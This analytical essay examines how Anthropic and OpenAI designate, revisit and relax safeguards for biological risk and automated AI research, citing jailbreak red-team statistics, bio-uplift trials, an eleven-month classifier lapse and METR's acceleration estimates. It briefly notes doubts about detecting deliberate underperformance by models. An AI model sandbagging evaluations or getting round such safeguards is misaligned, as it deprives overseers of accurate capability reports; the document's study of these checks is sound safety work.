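The standard also depends on the meaning of "robust". Anthropic interpreted it as significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and admitted that stricter readings were possible. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which could still mean 36 to 73 days a year. Scattered days are of limited use to an attacker who needs steady help for months, but the protection is much weaker if a few good answers are enough, and Anthropic acknowledged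 that it was less sure of its safeguards in that case.

A developer should also name the attackers that its security must stop. Anthropic did, so outsiders could see that it had removed some. OpenAI listed its security measures for ChatGPT agent, including a programme on insider risk, but it didn't name any class of attacker that they had to withstand, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its standard or later lowered it.

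Exemptions need scrutiny because they go to the users with the most expertise. A degree or a university address does not show that a user is harmless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. They show that monitoring can lead to action, but research that could support a weapon does not prove that anyone intended to build one.

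Finally, the evidence should come from the system the company released. Anthropic's largest public test before the launch of Opus 4 used earlier guards, trained on chemical weapons. Of the 339 testers who got past them on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, after an average of 50 hours. The guards on Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless queries, so Anthropic warned that they might be weaker. They stopped 98.3% of a set of previously successful attacks, against 93.1% for an older system, but that set cannot include techniques invented later.

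The later classifiers also did well, though the improvement between generations is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, and one weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newest. At the old rate, they would have found three or four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest system is therefore probably stronger, but one discovery is too few to show by how much.

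OpenAI tested more of its finished product. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI fixed all of them. OpenAI also ran two days of testers' traffic through its enforcement process, and its reviewers banned every active tester. In another trial, people without biology training took quizzes about two dangerous agents. Their average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI concluded that the product gave novices no large benefit, but the trial could have missed a modest one. The trial also had no group using the model without safeguards, so it cannot show whether the safeguards blocked dangerous help or the model could have provided little anyway.

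## Revisiting the decision as evidence arrives

In May 2025 Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further testing cleared the model. No test has cleared it, and Anthropic has since put stronger models under the same protections. In 2026 it concluded that the newest of these models met a threshold much like the one it could not rule out for Opus 4.

### From precaution to a finding

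Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly improved version of Opus 4, in August 2025. In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the company kept the model under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and referred readers to the Opus 4 card for the reasons. The improvement was too small for the RSP to require new tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, mainly to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, and Opus 4.1 did about as well as Opus 4. The company did not use the results to reconsider ASL-3.

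When Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, Anthropic put it under ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", which suggests it had found that the model crossed the threshold. But its explanation discussed only the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns state weapons programmes. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4, though less clearly than it would have liked. In a trial with experts, the model raised scores substantially, but the resulting protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic also admitted that it knew too little about state programmes to say which abilities would matter to them, and better tests of the model cannot remove that doubt.

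Anthropic has since replaced CBRN-3 with a similar threshold called CB-1, which leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". According to the essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic stated that the next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, met CB-1 but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its assessments "show" Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

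| Date | Model | Anthropic's stated ground or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Precaution carried over from Opus 4 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Demonstrated capabilities |
| By April 2026 | Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed, in the digest's wording |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met |

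The finding about Fable 5 does not show whether Opus 4, a much weaker model, was over the threshold. Opus 4 may have been over it all along, or Anthropic may have applied protections to a harmless model for a year before it had a dangerous one that needed them.

Anthropic has loosened its safeguards without lifting the designation. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked to avoid delaying general access by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly helped people with health or educational questions. Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

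Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have lifted a biological designation. OpenAI was still treating Astra as High in biology in September 2026. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a lifted designation at other developers, several of which have not published the results that would trigger a designation.

### The laboratory trial

Anthropic co-sponsored the largest trial on the question through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus AI models, including Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous content.

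The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, with no human guidance beyond safety training. After a test of measuring liquids, they attempted three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use as a tool. Together these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

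| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Just short of statistical significance |
| Three central tasks, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, estimate from pooled data | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

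The researchers chose the first row as their main outcome in advance, and AI made no detectable difference on it. They designed the pooled estimates afterwards, because so few people finished. But the AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. It had the most trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents.

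Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Only nine participants did, four of them in the AI group. With so few finishers, the study could easily have missed a large effect, but the result is still some evidence against one. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group about 25% of the time. If AI tripled the odds of finishing, about three in four finishers should have come from that group, and exactly four of the nine would do so only about 4% of the time.

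Suppose that someone began with a 20% belief that AI tripled the odds and an 80% belief that it made no difference. After the trial, the first belief should fall to

(0.2 × 0.039) / (0.2 × 0.039 + 0.8 × 0.246) ≈ 4%

If the feared effect is a doubling, the same 20% probability of danger falls only to about 9%. A developer facing the tradeoff in the earlier invented example, where safeguards were justified whenever that probability exceeded 1%, should therefore have kept them even after this result. The researchers would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

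The pooled estimate suggests that AI did not multiply success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. That limit applies only to single tasks. Gains multiply over a sequence, so a ratio of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would come to about 2.9 overall. The estimate for the actual sequence was only 1.32, probably because AI did not help people finish assembling DNA.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But it may understate what a determined person could do, because participants could work only during study hours and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

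### Larger effects at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices answered questions and solved problems at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models.

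This study collected many answers from a small number of people. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 with technical training did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, and a few found test questions online. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of the effect, because it is so large, but the study measured only knowledge and analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Neither study tested that group separately.

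Sceptics rely on the gap between the two results to argue that a novice who gained knowledge from AI would still lack the necessary hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers who count on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The laboratory trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend on skills learned from a teacher. The group's success also shows that this step did not require AI.

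A developer can also use a rival's model, rather than the internet, as the baseline for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, which tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an already available model. The difference was not statistically significant. Even a clear result would have shown only the marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already poses, and this can be near zero even when both models are dangerous.

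### Why a null result expires

Newer models are usually at least as capable as older ones, so if a trial shows that an old model gives dangerous help, the finding probably holds for its successors. A finding of no such help applies to the tested model and weaker ones, but not to the next release.

Test results on attack planning have already changed. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks in an experiment with models from the summer of 2023, and the teams with AI did not produce significantly more viable plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes that experiment in its review of earlier null results. Two years after the experiment, Anthropic's small trial of Opus 4 found an uplift of about 2.5 on a similar task. Anthropic attributed the change to better models, although the two trials also differed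 in participants and grading.

The laboratory result's relevance to Fable 5 depends on why people failed in 2025. Wrong DNA sequences are model errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make far fewer of them. If the remaining obstacle was handling cells or equipment, better answers might help less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. The trial is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe, but it provides good evidence about which obstacles to test next.

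### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower studies might have settled the matter, but stronger models were available by the time those studies finished.

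The laboratory trial started on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in the meantime. At that pace, a developer that waits for a full trial of each model before making a decision about it will decide after most customers have stopped using that model.

Anthropic kept the safeguards on its own products because of the ambiguity. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for its plan to use a crossed threshold as evidence that governments and rival developers should act too, because the company found that its own uncertainty weakened that case.

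Part of the ambiguity was avoidable. A developer cannot move a model out of the zone of ambiguity and classify it as dangerous without defining what would count as proof of danger, and Anthropic's planning trial may have had an upper line that no group could reach. Anthropic did eventually find that a model, Fable 5, met CB-1. It based that finding on its own assessments, and the laboratory study it cited that August still covered models from 2025. Since expert judgement was enough to declare a threshold crossed, Anthropic should explain why the same kind of evidence had not been enough earlier. According to Section 2 of the digest of the Mythos Preview card, the company now relies less on showing that a model is above or below a line and more on judging the overall risk. This approach suits ambiguous cases but makes the decision harder to check.

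### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, rates the risk from both known and novel biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a news item on Webull. "Low" describes the probability of an attack and not the damage it would do. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, gives the estimates behind the rating for novel weapons:

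- The chance that any one hostile actor makes a serious attempt is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds is also 1% to 10%.
- The chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% in a decade.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such actors. According to the commentary, the figures for attempts and accidental release look far too low given the historical record. Even if those figures are right, the top of the range is 0.2% a year for an event that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. That is a large expected loss however the company labels the risk, though AI would account for only part of it.

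A month later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provided some evidence about attempts. It includes biological misuse among the activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a security expert who reviewed the findings in advance, as calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. If he is right about who they were, state-sponsored developers are already trying to use AI for weapons work. The cases do not show how much Claude helped them, and none of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

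Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" actors seeking such weapons and now applies to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic concluded its models may provide significant uplift to these actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic could hardly have ruled out that its models crossed the threshold, so the change in wording decided the outcome without any new evidence that the models were safer.

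The new wording has some merit, because "significantly help" is vague and scarce expertise is a plausible bottleneck. But a model could also help by saving experts time or finding a design they would have missed. Anthropic still addressed novel weapons, introducing protective measures for both thresholds with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this kind of practice explicit, with warning levels between the thresholds based on which bottlenecks a model removes.

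### Safeguards that were off for eleven months

The Risk Report also disclosed that some ASL-3 protections had lapsed without anyone deciding to remove them. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no record that could have alerted them.

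Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but after discovering it, the company considered other unknown gaps of this kind more likely than before. It also raised its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had left out these platforms.

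### How to end a designation, and how to keep one working

A developer can prevent much of this confusion by writing down, when it designates a model as dangerous, which results would end the designation. The standard should be the same one the model would have had to meet to avoid the designation. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, that was a convincing case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A statistically insignificant difference does not meet this standard, because a small trial can produce one even when the model is dangerous. The developer should require the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift to fall below a preset limit, in a trial that includes people with some training and good prompting skills.

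*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* offers criteria of this sort, under which evaluators count only scenarios that aim at 100 or more casualties and measure how often users succeed across a whole group. Forecasts can help developers choose the limit. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A developer that considers a doubling unacceptable would need to set its limit well below fivefold.

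A trial must test the model in question or a stronger one, so a developer could get more from each trial by running it continuously. The developer could keep one internet-only group going and add a new group for each new model, starting with versions still in training. Hong and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they gave participants GPT-5 partway through.

The decision should not be left only to people who gain from the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the decision for Opus 4.5. Their approval may be enough to add safeguards, which costs the company money, but an outside reviewer with access to the full results should have to agree before the company saves money by lifting them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but did not request one in August.

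The developer should also lift protections in stages. It should relax the screening of harmless topics first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the protection of the weights last, because it cannot recover stolen weights.

The company can keep a provisional measure from becoming permanent by neglect by setting a review date and paying for the necessary tests in advance. The safeguards should not expire on that date, because expiry would reverse the burden of proof. If the evidence is still missing, the company should publish what it tried and how much legitimate research the safeguards have blocked.

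A review of the evidence would not have caught the lapse on the contractor platforms, because the designation officially remained in force throughout. Catching such lapses takes a separate, regular check in which staff send prohibited test questions through every route to the model, including internal ones, and raise an alarm whenever the model answers.

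## Deciding on a forecast: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based mainly on models it expected to build, whereas its biological designations had covered models it had already built and tested. The new decision also affected more of the company's business than those designations did. Blocking biology questions may lose Anthropic some customers, but slowing its research would delay what it was asking investors to fund as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that automating research is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

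### What it takes to meet the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is replacement, in which Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is acceleration, in which AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI.

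The conditions for acceleration have different standards of proof. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It need only be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

In the policy's example, a developer normally trains with three times as much computation each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computation still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

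Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model that gives equal weight to researchers' work and computing power for experiments, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A company whose researchers work only twice as fast is therefore probably well short of the threshold.

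### Two revisions in four months

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress, and its 2026 policy keeps a threshold only for the second, more demanding ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, changed how the company judges whether it has met the threshold. Anthropic described the update as mostly clarification but conceded that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive. It did not list those changes in the changelog.

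In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the pace of progress meets the threshold only if it is double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose that progress had been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. It is no faster than before, however, so it does not meet the threshold.

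Anthropic reasoned that progress might continue at a steady pace, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But even if progress never sped up, a company would still depend on AI for much of its research, and its staff could lose track of how their models were developed.

The new wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date as of which Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models. No published evidence shows that the wording changed the result. But Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard shortly before applying it to Opus 4, and each change made a rule easier to satisfy.

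### Just under two in August

Anthropic's earlier evidence on this threshold was weak. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February assessment of automated research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

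By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that the company said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

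*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was that progress had accelerated by a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a yearly gain of about 76 times (9 to the power of 1.97) instead of 81. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

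METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would almost certainly not have satisfied Anthropic's May 2025 rule for doubtful cases. The 2026 policy has no such rule, so Anthropic could privately consider it plausible that the threshold had been crossed without making a designation.

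### What METR found in the autumn

METR then examined the acceleration directly, spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had relied only on Anthropic's own report.

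METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis, October | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
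| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That matches METR's overall judgement, but METR's judgement covered only well-specified tasks, and its team was not unanimous. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% interval, the chance that the true acceleration was above 2 is roughly 40%, close to the chance that Opus 4's uplift had exceeded Anthropic's acceptable limit. The interval leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to analyse them.

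METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow period for Anthropic. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended period, so a slow baseline could make the threshold look closer than it was. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. With those models included, a lasting change in the trend looked more likely than a single jump.

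METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That finding bears on Anthropic's condition that the trend be likely to lead to even faster progress.

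Anthropic's employees had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's estimate of the speedup a doubling requires, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, argues that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. Faster researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training finished models. His model weights researchers' work at 0.55 and experimental computing power at 0.45. If the two grew at the same rate, researchers' work would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

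Even if he is right, Anthropic's condition may still be met, because 44% could count as a substantial part. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, automation also contributed to the rest. His argument matters more for deciding how to slow such progress, since it favours limiting computing power for research.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

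METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover forecasts for future models, METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

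METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. But METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other companies how to go faster.

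That defence is plausible, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of AI research could spread the danger the threshold is meant to address. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. The missing forecasts matter most because Anthropic based its next decision on them.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced the decision by amending the prospectus for its share offering. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that in the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". It also wrote there that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

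Anthropic was more specific in its amendment of 2 November, which said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had in the past identified an acceleration only afterwards. METR published its findings on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

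Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, is dated 9 November. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. The next day Anthropic filed another amendment, stating that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It also removed the sentence saying it had not designated any current model.

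The system card is compatible with the amended prospectus because it covers a single model, while the prospectus describes the company's expected pace. Zinner, who compared the filings, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may therefore have influenced the disclosure, since a company can be liable to investors if it leaves a material risk out of a prospectus.

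Relying on a forecast makes sense for this threshold because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, and METR used a year of scores to estimate the current rate. A company that waits for proof could discover that it passed the danger point months earlier. Anthropic admitted that this had already happened with an earlier acceleration. The forecast's weakness is that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

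### How this differs from the 2025 decisions

When Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, it chose caution. With automated research, it was unclear how fast progress was and how much of it came from AI, and Anthropic reached opposite decisions within three months. In August it judged that it was still below the threshold, based on an estimate just under a factor of two. In November it declared the threshold met, without claiming to have observed a doubling.

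Anthropic has not published what changed its assessment. New evidence may explain the change, including results from newer internal models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found rapid improvement in public models' abilities relevant to AI research, though these are becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic was cautious in the timing of its November decision, which it made before it had observed proof. But the decision rested on a prediction, "we expect to reach this pace", which required more evidence than its 2025 designation, when it only had to be unable to rule the danger out. Yet Anthropic attached fewer immediate consequences to the prediction. Opus 4 had launched with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had paused some internal work over its doubt about Astra. After the November determination, Anthropic said that it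 was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

Several of the policy's strongest commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has concluded that it has met the threshold as a company, but it has not named a model that has done so.

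| Commitment | When it applies | After 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, and alignment assessments | At the threshold | Applies, mostly as public goals |
| Discussion of whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and meets the recommended standards | In each Risk Report, every three to six months | Due by mid-February 2027 |
| Separate risk analysis within 30 days | When a model in internal use poses significantly greater research risks than any already analysed | A forecast alone does not start the clock |
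| Full outside review | When a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model | Depends on designating a model |
| Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When Anthropic has or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Possible |
| Delay until safety is at least as good as competitors' | For highly capable models, if strong evidence shows that all such competitors can contain the risk | Depends on designating a model |

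The policy doesn't explain what happens when a company meets the threshold before any of its models does. This can happen because acceleration describes progress across many models, while "highly capable" describes a single model. Anthropic says the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of highly capable models, but it also defines those models by the threshold, so neither passage answers the question.

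It is unclear whether the determination alone is enough to require outside review. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider, which suggests that it is. But according to a footnote, the plan only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and the detailed rule on outside review applies only if there is a highly capable model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in either case.

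The duty to delay while in the lead is the main commitment that a forecast could trigger. If Anthropic's expectation is firm enough for the November determination, a highly capable model may also be imminent. Even then, the duty would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement is not clear evidence of this, because OpenAI has doubts about catching deliberate underperformance. If Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are, it has no duty to delay under this commitment.

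Anthropic had already put some of the planned measures in place. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, it completed its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty participants. The company had compared an automated system with bounties on its biological classifiers.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to protect its model weights from top state hackers, prevent even its chief executive from using models to cause a catastrophe, and make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards unilaterally.

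### Criticism before the share sale

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signatories condemned Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself and called for limits on its political influence. Signatories include the author Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face.

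Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic the worst offender. He accused its leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic made much the same argument to investors in a public filing, so "privately" is at least partly wrong. But the contradiction Tegmark describes is real, because Anthropic told investors that its business depends on a kind of progress it also considers potentially catastrophic.

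Anthropic says no company can solve this problem alone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, naming AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to strongly consider pausing even when no specific commitment requires it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, the company agrees to host outside evaluators regardless of what others do, but treats the rest of a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together.

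The competitive argument is a serious reason against a long pause by one company, but a weaker reason for leaving the November decision so vague. Anthropic could say whether it considers a highly capable model imminent, and whether it believes it has a clear lead, without telling its rivals how to build such a model. Outsiders would then know whether its promise to delay applied.

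## Predicting whether a company will keep its precaution

Anthropic's claim that no developer can hold back alone is a claim about incentives, and a simple model makes it precise enough to test. The earlier formula for expected losses counts all the harm that safeguards would prevent, whoever suffers it. A company that looks only to its own interests counts less. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, and let *R* be its private gain from being careful, which includes customers' trust, staff who stay, lower liability and influence on regulation. The company adds safeguards unprompted only if

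*s* × *p* × *e* × *H* + *R* > *C*

In the earlier invented example, safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of the $10 billion in harm expected from a dangerous model. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the safeguards are worth $500 million to society. A company that bears 2% of the harm saves only $10 million by adding them, so it does so only if *R* is above $40 million.

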